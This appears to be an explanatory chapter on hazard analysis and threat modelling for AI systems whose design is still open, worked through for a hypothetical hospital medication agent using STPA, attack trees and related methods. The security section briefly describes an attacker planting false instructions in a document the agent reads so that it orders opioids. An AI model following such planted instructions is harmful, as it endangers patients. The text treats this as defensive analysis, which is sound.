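# Assessing risk in AI systems before their architecture is fixed

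## What is known and unknown before a design is settled

Risk assessment means finding out how a system could cause harm, how bad the harm would be and how often to expect it. Engineers normally do this on a design. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American report on systems whose errors can injure or kill, gives the usual order: identify the hazards, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, develop safeguards, write safety requirements, then design. Although design comes last in this order, the hazard analysis covers component failures, which nobody can list until there are components, and according to the report it depends on "correct and complete knowledge" of the system.

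AI project teams often have to make safety decisions without that knowledge because the system may still be a concept, a set of competing designs, or an untrained model.

A hypothetical hospital wants an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act through other software, to handle 2,000 medication orders a day. Nearly everything about the agent's design is undecided. It could use one model or several, with one drafting orders and another checking them. It could read only the current medication list or the whole patient record. Its tools could be limited to looking up drug interactions, or they could also send orders to the pharmacy. The hospital also hasn't decided whether a clinician will approve each order or the agent will place orders itself.

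A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer may have settled every component and still not know what the model will be able to do, because it has not been trained yet.

### The basic terms

Architecture means the choice of a system's parts, what each may do, and how they connect. The parts include models, tools, permissions and human approvals, so the hospital's question about clinicians is a question about architecture. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word more narrowly, for the layout of a neural network.)

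A loss is an outcome that those responsible for the system will not accept, such as a patient's death. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013) that losses include more than death and injury. She also counts destroyed property, failed missions and environmental harm. The hospital might add a leak of patient records, or a ward that cannot get medicines because the ordering system is down.

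A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. For the hospital agent, one hazard is an active order for a dangerous dose in the pharmacy's queue. The patient may still escape harm if a pharmacist notices the order or the patient happens to tolerate the dose.

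A threat agent is a person, group or other actor who might deliberately cause a loss, such as a thief after opioids or someone who plants false instructions in a document that the AI agent will read. Likelihood is the probability or frequency of a harmful event. Risk combines likelihood with severity, which is how bad the loss would be, usually by multiplying the two. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessment of AI risks into identification, which finds the sources of harm, and analysis, which evaluates their likelihood and severity. A team can do a good deal of identification before it can estimate likelihood or severity.

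### Which half of the formula is available

Severity is mostly known from the start. A patient's death is equally grave whether the hospital uses one model or four. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, describes a seven-level specification in which definitions of accidents and information about hazards belong to level 1, the system's purpose, while the architecture does not appear until level 3. The hospital can therefore list its possible losses and rank them by gravity before it chooses an architecture. It can't judge scale, which is one part of severity, until the architecture is known. A clinician's slip usually harms one patient, but a single model with a mistaken rule about a drug could repeat the mistake across every ward on the same day.

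Likelihood is the missing term, and a little arithmetic shows how badly it is missing. At 2,000 orders a day the agent handles 730,000 a year. Let *e* be the share of orders that contain a dangerous error and *c* the share of those errors that a clinician catches. The number that get through each year is

730,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the hospital guesses that *e* lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and that a clinician approving orders would catch nine errors in ten. At the higher error rate with no approval step, 730 dangerous orders get through in a year, while at the lower rate with an approval step, fewer than one does. Both results are compatible with the current concept, though they differ by a factor of a thousand. The value of *e* depends on models and records that the hospital has not chosen. The value of *c* is zero unless the hospital opts for approvals, and even then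 it depends on how carefully tired clinicians read orders at the end of a shift. Deliberate attacks have no similar formula, because their likelihood depends on people who have not yet seen the system.

Leveson writes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) that quantitative information usually does not exist early in design, and that subjective judgments of likelihood are usually adequate for the decisions made then. Such judgments are also what an AI team has to work with at this stage, but it is harder to say whether they are adequate for AI.

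### Three kinds of openness

"The design is not settled" can mean that nobody has chosen the parts, that nobody knows how the chosen parts will behave, or that nobody knows who will use the system and for what. Different decisions resolve these unknowns, and some are never resolved.

Undecided parts of the design are the easiest to deal with. The hospital settles these by choosing its models, granting permissions and deciding about approvals. Engineers mark the end of this process with a design freeze, after which changes go through a formal procedure. These decisions can still change. Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, followed the development of unmanned aircraft at one aerospace company and found that engineers later revised more than half of the decisions from the concept phase. An AI project may also have to revise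 its design when a supplier withdraws or replaces a model.

Some of a system's behaviour is still unknown after all its parts have been listed. Engineers can compare ordinary software with a written specification, but the National Academies say that for a learned component, the data are the specification. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. The same report describes an image classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A diagram of the system would not have revealed this. Training determines what the model does, but people learn only some of it by testing, in the situations they thought to test. Retraining makes the behaviour uncertain again. The hospital can reduce this uncertainty by buying a model that others have already tested, though their tests will not have covered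 its own records and tools. Unknown behaviour is most of the problem for the developer of a frontier model, which cannot reduce it this way before training.

Not knowing how a system will be used matters because safety depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. Leveson gives the example of a valve, whose reliability can be stated on its own, but which cannot meaningfully be called safe without knowing what it is connected to. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot, which needs limits on its force around frail people in a care home, but in a factory chiefly needs a way to be disabled before maintenance. They also report from experience with an electric motor for vehicles that it is hard to analyse a component for all its possible uses. The motor might be fitted at each wheel, at the rear axle only, or in a mixed arrangement, and covering every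 arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design.

The hospital can close much of this gap by limiting the agent to adult wards, a fixed list of drugs and named staff, but it cannot determine in advance what its patients will be like. The National Academies describe many such settings as open worlds, where new things, including new diseases, appear even when a system is operating exactly where its designers intended. The gap is far wider for a frontier model. Its developer can restrict access, but users can adapt the model after release, and the developer cannot list in advance everything they will do with it.

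### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem. People can easily change a young technology, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know which changes to make. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is embedded in industries and habits, and changing it is slow and expensive. Tan and colleagues cite David Ullman's similar argument about engineering, that freedom to design shrinks as knowledge of the design problem grows.

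In the first month, the hospital can remove the agent's tool for sending orders to the pharmacy by deleting a line from the design document. Two years later, the wards may have reorganised their shifts around the tool. By then the hospital will know how often the agent makes mistakes, but acting on that knowledge will be much harder.

Collingridge put more faith in choosing technologies that remain easy to correct than in better forecasting. For the hospital, that would mean favouring permissions it can withdraw in an afternoon over ones that whole departments come to depend on. Some knowledge of a technology's effects is available early, including which losses are possible and how grave they would be. The dilemma treats all such knowledge as arriving late, so it applies most fully to what is still unknown about how the system will behave and how people will use it.

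### The case for starting early

The Atlas missile programme of the 1950s is the standard cautionary example. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet entering service, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during tests. Leveson quotes an Air Force manual on one silo that was lost when its elevator failed over the last five feet of lowering a missile. The designers had sized the counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but had not considered that crews would have to lower it with the fuel still aboard after a test. They could have asked how crews would use the elevator at the concept stage, without failure rates or finished drawings. Investigators of the early losses found so many deficiencies that fixing them would have cost more than the Air Force would pay, so it retired the whole weapon system.

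Late analysis also tends to produce results when major changes are no longer practical. *Engineering a Safer World* treats this as close to inevitable, because safety specialists do their studies while the designers are making the decisions. The designers then defend the design they have and later patch it. With early findings, they can remove a hazard instead. If the hospital never gives its agent the power to place orders, it does not need an alarm for orders that no human has seen.

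Cost figures also support early assessment, at least for defects in general. Tan and colleagues cite a report from Ricoh, the copier maker, that fixing a defect cost $35 during design and $690,000 in the field. Sometimes the law requires early assessment. Irigoyen and colleagues note that since 2019, Canadian federal projects that automate decisions about people have had to complete an impact assessment, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, before any code ships.

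The most quoted argument for early work is that designers make 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions affecting safety at the concept stage, but the sourcing for this figure is weak and the details vary. Leveson's 2003 white paper places the 70 to 90 per cent in concept development and requirements definition, and cites a 1980 book by William Johnson, *MORT Safety Assurance Systems*, without giving any data. *An Introduction to System Safety* gives the same percentages with no source, and adds architectural design to the early phases. *Engineering a Safer World* gives 70 to 80 per cent of the most critical decisions, places them all in early concept development, and attributes the figure to Frola and Miller, who "claim" it. Fleming and Leveson's 2015 slides, *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, give the figure as "80% of Safety Decisions" and date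 Frola and Miller's work to 1984.

Both the percentage and the phases it covers vary between sources, and the citations lead back to two works from the early 1980s with no count of decisions along the way. It is not obvious how to count them, since letting the agent place orders and choosing the type size of its dose warnings would each be one decision. The change in phases also matters, because a figure that includes architectural design is of rather little use for judging work done before there is an architecture.

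The drone study is the nearest thing to a test, but it measured cost, not safety. Tan and colleagues used change requests, failure reports and workshops with the engineers to trace missed requirements back to the decisions that caused them. Decisions before design freeze accounted for 86 per cent of expected programme cost, which they read as support for the familiar rule that early design fixes 80 per cent of cost. But only 34 per cent was determined before concept freeze. The other 52 points were determined while engineers were turning the chosen concept into a detailed design. The same paper lists ten well-known design defects from other projects. The three with perhaps the plainest danger to life (a submarine too heavy to surface, a skyscraper too weak for the wind, and aircraft batteries that caught fire) all arose after design freeze. Ten well-known cases are weak evidence, but they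 do not support the claim. The reasonable conclusion is that early decisions matter a great deal and that nobody has measured how much of a system's safety they determine.

### The case against

The main objection to early analysis is that it produces little of use. In *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) want safety work to start at conception, but they concede that existing tools are ineffective at that stage and call this the primary barrier. Their slides reproduce a hazard table for a planned air traffic system. One row lists the failure of a hardware component, describes it as "self explanatory" and gives its cause as equipment failure. The entry is true but doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

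Much early analysis is also wasted if engineers revise half of their concept decisions, and a team that tries to cover every design still under consideration faces the same burden as McDermid and colleagues did with their motor. Worse, early numbers can be misleading. *Engineering a Safer World* describes safety programmes that assign figures to things nobody can quantify, and the figures always seem to meet the target.

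These objections are strong against analysis that begins with parts and failure rates, but much weaker against work that begins with losses, because most design changes leave the list of losses intact. The *STPA Handbook* makes this claim for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback instead of broken parts. A team can start STPA on a concept and refine it as the design fills in. Three other practices also work with an unfinished design. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a plan, prototype or system fail or cause harm. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property; when the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. A gate is a decision point that work may pass only if stated evidence meets stated criteria. The hospital might place its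 first gate just before the agent connects to live patient records.

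## Finding hazards from the system's purpose

The hospital can list its losses before it has chosen any part of its agent. Getting from losses to hazards is harder, because one of the most widely used methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from a list of parts. For each part, an engineer writes down how it could fail, why, and what the failure would do to the whole product. The list for a syringe pump would include the motor, the battery and the pressure sensor. The list for the hospital's agent is empty, or has a single entry, "language model", with the failure mode "wrong answer".

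Even a full list of parts would not reveal every hazard. The *STPA Handbook* collects accidents in which every part worked. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion triggered the device, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks had pulled the cars ashore. An engineer could have checked every component of the device and found nothing wrong.

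Engineers have two older methods for analyzing hazards before a system has parts. One is preliminary hazard analysis, in which a team fills in a table with a row for each hazardous condition and columns for its causes, effects and severity. Fleming and Leveson argue that without a design, a team can name only very generic causes. The air traffic hazard table in their slides lists "human error" as the cause of a controller entering a wrong flight path, with a comment that someone should research human factors. The row on hardware failure has a bigger problem. The team rated redundant systems as a strong protection and the remaining risk as low, but then noted that the existing system, on which the new one is based, has no true backup.

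Functional hazard assessment starts from what the system is for. *Architecture-Led Safety Process* (Feiler, Delange and colleagues, 2016) lists it among the aircraft industry's recommended practices. A team lists the system's functions, asks what would happen if each one were not performed, performed wrongly, or performed when nobody wanted it, and then grades the consequences by severity. The hospital could do this now, since "send an order to the pharmacy" is a function whether one model performs it or four. But a team that considers functions one at a time can easily miss conflicts between two functions that both work, such as carrying cars and preventing their theft.

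### From losses to safety constraints

STPA tries to find hazards by treating safety as a matter of control. On this view, accidents happen when someone or something gives a command that is wrong in the circumstances, or doesn't give one that is needed. *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* (Leveson, 2018) proposes using STPA to write general safety requirements before there is an architecture, so that the requirements can help engineers choose one.

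The analysts first identify the losses and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then turn each hazard into a safety constraint, a condition the system must always meet to prevent that hazard. The constraint doesn't specify how the system should meet it. In the slides for the same paper, Leveson does this for an aircraft's brakes. One loss is death or serious injury. A hazard that could lead to it is an aircraft on the ground coming too close to other objects, which can happen if it decelerates too little after landing. The matching constraint is that the aircraft must slow down within a set number of seconds of a braking command. This constraint holds whether the brakes are hydraulic or electric, and whether a pilot or a computer applies them.

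For the hospital, take the loss in which a medicine, or the lack of one, kills or seriously harms a patient. At least two system states can lead to it. An order that is dangerous for its patient may be active in the pharmacy's queue, or a patient who urgently needs a medicine may have no active order for it. A team building an agent to write orders will naturally think of bad orders and may forget the missing ones. The constraints are:

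- No order that is dangerous for its patient may be active.
- Every patient who urgently needs a medicine must have an active order for it within a set time.

These constraints conflict. A hospital could avoid every dangerous order by ordering nothing, and most ways of making orders safer, such as an extra check, also delay them. Recording this conflict at the start is better than discovering it after someone has designed the checks.

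### Drawing who controls what

The analysts next draw a diagram of control. Its boxes represent the processes being controlled and their controllers, which are the people, organisations or programs that can give commands. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback. Leveson stresses that the diagram models functions, not architecture, so a team can draw it before choosing equipment.

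Each controller also has a process model, which is STPA's term for the controller's representation of the state of whatever it controls. For a person this is a mental model, while for ordinary software it may be a few variables.

Management sits at the top of the hospital's diagram and sets the rules on who may order which drugs. The analysts could label the box below it "prescriber", meaning whoever or whatever can make an order active. The prescriber's commands go to the pharmacy and the nurses, who supply the medicines and give them to the patient. Feedback comes back up as test results, allergy records, bedside observations and reports that a nurse has given a dose.

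The label "prescriber" is deliberately vague because the prescriber may turn out to be a clinician, the agent, a pair of models, or the agent and a clinician together. The analysts should take the analysis as far as they can without assuming any of these.

### Four types of unsafe command

For each command in the diagram, the analysts look for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. STPA gives them four types to check: a needed command is not given; a command is unsafe in itself; a command comes too early, too late or out of order; or a command stops too soon or lasts too long. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts STPA for AI, divides a complete entry into five parts: the controller, the command, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances, and the hazard it leads to. Analysts are probably most tempted to leave out the circumstances, but the entry is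 useless without them, because whether an order for morphine is safe, for example, depends on the patient.

The hospital's prescriber has two relevant commands, activating an order and stopping one. The table gives one unsafe command of each type. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are times the hospital has to set.

| Type | Unsafe command | Safety constraint |
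|---|---|---|
| Needed but missing | The prescriber does not activate an antibiotic order for a patient with signs of sepsis | A patient with signs of sepsis must have an active antibiotic order within *t*₁ minutes, unless the record shows another diagnosis |
| Unsafe in itself | The prescriber activates a penicillin order for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy | No patient may have an active order for a drug to which the record shows an allergy |
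| Wrong time or order | The prescriber activates a new blood thinner before stopping the old one | No patient may have active orders for two blood thinners at once, except in combinations on the hospital's list |
| Too long or too short | The prescriber leaves an opioid order active after the patient no longer needs it | No opioid order may stay active for more than *t*₂ hours without a fresh decision to continue it |

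The missing antibiotic falls under the hazard of a patient without a needed order, and the other three entries under the hazard of a dangerous active order. The hospital's doctors and pharmacists can set *t*₁ and *t*₂ and list the permitted combinations now, because none of these depends on which model the hospital buys.

### Causal scenarios

The last step is to ask why a controller would give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not take effect. A common answer is that the controller's process model is wrong. Software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander shut off the descent engines once sensors on the legs registered a landing. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded, so the software recorded a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. The engineers had started the software early to even out the processor load, and nobody had included the false signals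 in its requirements.

In Leveson's braking example, an automatic system fails to brake because its data show the aircraft already slowing as fast as it should. The wheels may be slipping on a wet runway, which makes their speed a poor guide to the aircraft's speed. Engineers could give the system another source of information about deceleration. They can make this feedback a requirement without estimating how often runways are wet.

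The hospital can treat its two blood thinners the same way. Suppose a doctor decides to stop the old drug and writes this in the patient's notes, but nobody tells the pharmacy. A prescriber who relies on the notes would see a patient on no blood thinner and activate the new order. Alternatively, the prescriber might send the stop command while the pharmacy's system is down, then activate the new order without knowing that the command never arrived. Both scenarios lead to the same further constraint, that the prescriber must see the pharmacy's record of active orders before activating another. A tired doctor could make these mistakes as easily as a language model, so the constraint is worth having even if the hospital drops the project.

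### The air traffic case

In 2015 Fleming and Leveson, two of STPA's developers, wrote that it was more useful later in development, and they proposed a variant for early concepts, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). By 2018 both the handbook and Leveson's paper recommended starting STPA itself during early concept work. These positions differ less than they seem to, because STECA keeps STPA's losses, hazards, constraints and control diagram, and mainly adds a way to build the diagram when the team has only a prose document.

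That document is usually a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system and for what. For each passage, the analyst identifies the subject, its role in a control loop (controller, actuator, sensor or controlled process), what it does in that role, and the reason for reading the passage that way. An actuator carries out a controller's commands. The analyst then joins the loops into one diagram and checks that every safety constraint has somebody responsible for it and that no other goal conflicts with it. Every controller should also be able to act on its process and learn the result. Where several controllers can act on the same process, their commands and their models of the process should agree. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) gives a longer treatment based on control theory.

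Fleming and Leveson applied the variant to Trajectory-Based Operations, the planned air traffic system whose hazard table they had criticised. Under the plan, software would compute an agreed path for each aircraft, fixed in time as well as space. The concept document gave air traffic controllers two duties, to keep aircraft apart and to keep each aircraft on its agreed path. These duties are usually compatible. But if one aircraft has left its path and another strays onto that path, a controller who tells the first pilot to return could cause a collision while carrying out the second duty. From this, Fleming and Leveson derived the constraint that keeping aircraft apart takes precedence in all procedures, algorithms and displays. They also derived a more detailed requirement that the display should make the separation alert more prominent when alerts for both problems occur together.

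The diagram also showed that an aircraft could receive approved paths from both air traffic controllers and its airline's operations centre. Engineers could write rules to keep the two consistent, but Fleming and Leveson suggest it may be simpler to reassign control so that the airline's centre no longer negotiates paths for active flights. At the concept stage, engineers can make this change by editing a document.

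According to Fleming and Leveson, the project's own analysis had left out interactions between components entirely. Their side-by-side comparison is less direct than they present it, because the two rows describe different hazards. The project's row concerns a controller who enters the wrong path by mistake, while theirs concerns a controller who gives an instruction just as the concept intends. The comparison therefore shows that they found a hazard the project's team had missed, not that they explained the same hazard better. The project's team had also recorded that the new operations might overload controllers, which is a more useful entry than "human error". Fleming and Leveson report finding "many more types of scenarios" but do not count them, and they were testing their own method.

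### Which constraints survive a change of design

A team with several candidate designs can save work by finding the hazards the designs share. *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat) compares two designs for a quarry where driverless haulers take commands from a central fleet-control system. Sometimes a worker has to take over a hauler by remote control. In one design the remote control requests the hauler's release directly from fleet control, and in the other it sends the request through the hauler. In both designs, the hauler may briefly have left the fleet without yet being connected to the remote control, and may then have no working emergency stop. A constraint that some emergency stop must always reach the hauler would apply to either design.

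Baumgart and colleagues also show that FMEA can be somewhat useful for analyzing a concept. They treated whole systems, such as a hauler or fleet control, as the components and added rows for the messages between them. This required a diagram of the message sequence for each design, so they could apply the method only after someone had worked out the candidate designs in some detail.

The four constraints in the hospital's table involve only orders, records, times and patients, and they apply to every candidate design. More constraints appear once the hospital picks a design.

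If a clinician must approve every order, the patient's condition can change between the draft and the approval. The agent might correctly draft an order at eight in the morning for a patient with healthy kidneys, and a blood test at eleven might show that the kidneys are failing. A clinician who approves the order at noon, from a screen that still shows the old results, activates a dangerous order. Approval must therefore lapse when a relevant part of the record changes. This design also needs a constraint on workload. At one minute per order, approving 2,000 orders a day takes just over 33 hours, or about four full shifts of doing nothing else. If the hospital doesn't provide those hours, clinicians will approve orders without reading them.

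If the agent places orders itself, there is no approval that can lapse, but someone must be able to stop all its ordering at once and find every active order it has placed. Stopping the agent creates the other hazard, that patients go without medicines they need, so this design also requires another way of ordering that staff still know how to use.

If one model drafts orders and another checks them, the checker must receive more than the drafter's summary of the patient. Otherwise it can't catch an allergy that the summary omits. Doctors will surely keep the power to order directly, so each patient will have two prescribers, much as each aircraft had two sources of approved paths. Each prescriber must therefore have access to the other's pending orders.

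The hospital can compare these lists without estimating probabilities and ask which constraints it could realistically enforce. It shouldn't choose a design just because its list is the shortest, since protections such as an approval step add constraints of their own. Deciding which hazards matter most is a separate task.

### Trials on AI systems

The evidence that this kind of analysis works for AI comes mostly from worked examples, and in 2024 Rismani and colleagues could find only a handful. They added three by applying STPA to a statistical model, a reinforcement learning system, and a text-to-image model. The statistical model, which was still being designed in the Netherlands, was meant to warn of sepsis in preterm infants before doctors suspected it. Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA's main steps carry over to AI with a few adaptations. People agree that a plane crash is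 a loss but often disagree about harms from AI, so the researchers count a loss whenever a system disregards or violates something a stakeholder values.

They turned their experience into a guideline for people without safety training. Four people tried an early draft, and their comments led to clearer wording. A trial with four people can show whether a guideline is readable, but not whether newcomers who follow it will find the hazards that matter.

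Labour is another obstacle. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, call STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts, but the handbook calls it much cheaper than the traditional methods. Both may be right. Aircraft makers already pay for hazard analysis and may save money by switching to STPA. Most software teams would otherwise do no hazard analysis, so for them STPA is extra work.

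Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the labour by using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for much of the listing in their analysis of an app that recommends hiking trails. With its help they listed 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Working through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then merged the hazards into 50, while a person supervised how finely to divide them. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of the results, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. The model also proposed 10 to 15 possible controls for each hazard, and people decided which were relevant.

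The quality of the list is uneven. One loss is "lack of personalization", and the hazard that leads to it is that the system does not support customisation, which is nearly the same thing. Another hazard is that the system lacks a central dashboard. A dashboard is a solution, and the hazard it would address is presumably that the app could give bad advice for weeks without anyone noticing. Hong and colleagues did add monitoring to their design, but when they analysed it, they found nothing to ensure that an operator would check the dashboard regularly. Their trial covered only one fairly harmless app, and newer models may well write better lists. Still, it shows that generating candidate hazards now takes little effort, so most of the remaining work is in judging them.

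In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to one published sketch of a safety case and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius also observes that developers describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. To indicate the effort required, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Those defects had probably led to at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned reliability and looked back at an existing service, so it provides little evidence about applying the method to systems at the concept stage.

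Before training, the developer of a frontier model can at least draw a diagram of its own organisation. Managers can start or pause a training run, and grant or withdraw access to the model. Each of these commands can go wrong in the four ways. For example, managers might release the model before staff have finished testing it for dangerous capabilities, or pause a run only after the model has internet access. The developer can write such entries without knowing what the model will be able to do. The model itself is harder to analyse. A model that acts through tools is also a controller, and analysts can list every command its tools allow, but the diagram doesn't show which of those commands the model will tend to give, or in what circumstances. The developer has to learn that from tests.

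### How the analysis goes wrong

The most common mistake at this stage is probably to include a design decision in the diagram without noticing. Feiler and colleagues point out that teams make implicit assumptions, and often explicit decisions, about architecture while they are still writing down goals and requirements. Leveson's own braking example includes an automatic braking system, and one of the resulting requirements is that the crew must not switch off its control unit during automatic braking. That requirement is sensible for an aircraft that has such a unit, but it can only be written after someone has decided to include one.

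If a hospital wrote the constraint "the clinician must reject dangerous orders", it would be choosing an approval step without discussing it. Teams can catch this mistake by looking for constraints that name a part nobody has agreed on. To test such a constraint, a team can redraw the diagram for a rival design. If the constraint no longer makes sense, it applies to only one design, and the team should label it that way.

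Another fault is a constraint that nobody could test. One constraint in the air traffic study has "TBD", for "to be determined", where a number should be, and so does Leveson's constraint on how soon an aircraft must slow down. Engineers can't test these yet, but they can see what is missing, and the project can assign someone to supply it. A constraint such as "the agent must handle allergies appropriately" is just as untestable but has no visible gap. The hospital can check each constraint by asking a pharmacist to describe an order that would break it. If two pharmacists disagree about whether an order breaks the constraint, the wording needs more work.

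With AI, it also matters where a constraint applies. Nobody can confirm by inspecting a language model that it will never suggest penicillin for an allergic patient, but the hospital can test whether such an order can become active by sending some to a copy of the pharmacy's system. The table's constraints therefore apply only to active orders, not to the model's drafts.

Two competent teams may also produce different lists from the same concept. Some of the difference comes only from how finely they divide hazards, as when Hong and colleagues reduced 1,159 hazards to 50, so comparing entries is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 20 unsafe commands, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 26. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If its 18 are also 60 per cent of all the unsafe commands,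 the total is 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30, and about four are still missing.

Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams trained on the same handbook tend to miss the same hazards, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. A small overlap is therefore good evidence that the lists are incomplete, but a large one may come from shared training, so it is only weak evidence that they are complete.

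No analysis of this kind includes proof that it has found everything. The *STPA Handbook* reports that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found, and many more. This claim comes from the method's developers, and a method can find more causes than others and still miss many. In 2016 Feiler and colleagues described STPA as promising but still in its research phase, and noted that the aircraft safety industry had not yet evaluated it extensively.

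The handbook's best evidence comes from cases where an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only those using STPA found its cause. The hospital could run a similar test. It could take a few dozen serious medication incidents from its files, keep them from the analysts, and count how many match a scenario in the finished analysis. But people wrote the orders in those incidents, so a good score would not show that the analysts had foreseen the mistakes specific to a language model.

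## Analysing security before attackers can be named

All the hazards found so far can occur without anyone intending harm. But a thief after the hospital's opioids could cause some of them on purpose, and would look for the easiest way to do it. Security engineers plan for such people by threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them, preferably before anyone writes code.

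The usual methods need a diagram of how data moves through the system, a list of likely attackers, and an estimate of how likely each attack is to succeed. At the concept stage, the hospital can draw a rough diagram and name a few attackers, but it has no basis for estimating those likelihoods.

### Two ordinary methods

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, relies mainly on the diagram. Analysts go through the diagram node by node, looking for six types of threat whose initials spell the name. *Risk Assessment, Threat Modeling and Security Testing in SDLC* (Kamal, Chuah and colleagues, 2020) lists them as spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying responsibility for an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (doing something without authority). For the hospital, a forged clinician's login would be spoofing and an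 altered allergy record would be tampering. The analysts can write both down now, but they can't say how much damage the forged login would do, because the hospital hasn't decided whether clinicians will use their logins to approve the agent's orders.

The student thesis *The Influence of Architectural Styles on Security* (Tänzer, 2013) used attack trees to compare designs for an organisation that issues digital certificates, before anyone had built them. The root of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, and the branches are ways of reaching it, down to concrete attacks at the leaves. Most branches are alternatives, joined by OR, but attacks that work only in combination are joined by AND. The analyst gives each leaf a risk value and works upwards. An OR node usually takes the highest value among its children, and an AND node the lowest. Tänzer concedes that the values are mostly educated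 guesses and that the tree omits attacks nobody has thought of.

Suppose the attacker's goal is to get opioids from the pharmacy without a medical need. One branch is to steal a doctor's login. Another is to plant a false instruction in a document that the agent reads AND get the resulting order past whoever checks it. The hospital can't put a value on any of these leaves, but it can see from the tree's structure that the first branch needs one success and the second needs two, whoever the attacker is.

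### Beginning from the loss

William Young and Nancy Leveson extended STPA to security as STPA-Sec. The two methods are the same up to the list of unsafe commands. When analysts then ask why a controller would give such a command, STPA-Sec adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. Analysts leave attackers until this late step because attackers are numerous and outside the defenders' control, while a system has far fewer ways of reaching a loss, and its designers can address those.

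In the earlier example, a patient ended up on two blood thinners because the decision to stop the old one never reached the pharmacy. An attacker could cause the same overlap by deleting the old drug from the list the prescriber reads. The accident led to the constraint that the prescriber must see the pharmacy's own record. This also helps against the attacker, unless the attacker can alter that record too.

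The analysts can therefore ask what any adversary would have to control to cause the loss. To get a dangerous order into the pharmacy's queue, an adversary must control the prescriber, the information the prescriber relies on, the link that carries the order, or the pharmacy's record of it. This list applies to a disgruntled nurse or a criminal gang, and to every candidate design.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a similar approach for power grids and other infrastructure, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It starts from the assumption that a network targeted by a skilled and determined adversary "can and will be penetrated". *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that the attacker already has access, all the passwords, expert knowledge of the equipment and enough money for any tools. The team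 then lists events that would cripple the organisation, removes those that nobody could cause through a computer, and scores the rest by severity alone.

In their example for an electricity company, each event gets a score of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each of six weighted criteria. The area affected, the duration and the breadth of the attack have a weight of 3, safety and confidence in the restored system a weight of 2, and cost a weight of 1. The maximum is 70 points. A power failure that wrecked a steam turbine and led to $42 million in repairs and lost income scored 38 points, or 54 per cent of the maximum.

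A hospital should not copy these weights. An attack that kills one patient and has no other effect would score 10 out of 70, while a long, widespread outage that hurts nobody would score 45. Even at the top weight of 3, the death would score only 15 out of 75. The hospital would do better to automatically list any event that could kill a patient and use the scores for the rest.

The team next maps the systems involved in the worst events, works out how an attacker would cause them, and looks for choke points that many routes share. This needs details of real equipment, so a team with only a concept can do it in outline at best. The last phase, choosing protections, is more useful early on. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a storage tank with a computer-controlled pump. If an overflow would be a disaster, engineers can fit a separate float switch that physically cuts the pump's power,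 so that even an attacker with complete control of the computer could not flood the site.

Similarly, each of the hospital's drug cabinets could enforce a daily limit on opioids per patient, which staff could change only with a physical key. An attacker who controlled the agent and the whole network still could not exceed the limit. Some patients legitimately need more, so a senior pharmacist would have to hold the key.

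### Beginning from the assets

Analysts can also start with what an attacker might want to steal, alter or disable. They identify the assets and the damage that could follow from an attack before they consider how feasible the attack would be. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) takes this order from ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's security standard, which defines an asset as anything that has value or contributes to value.

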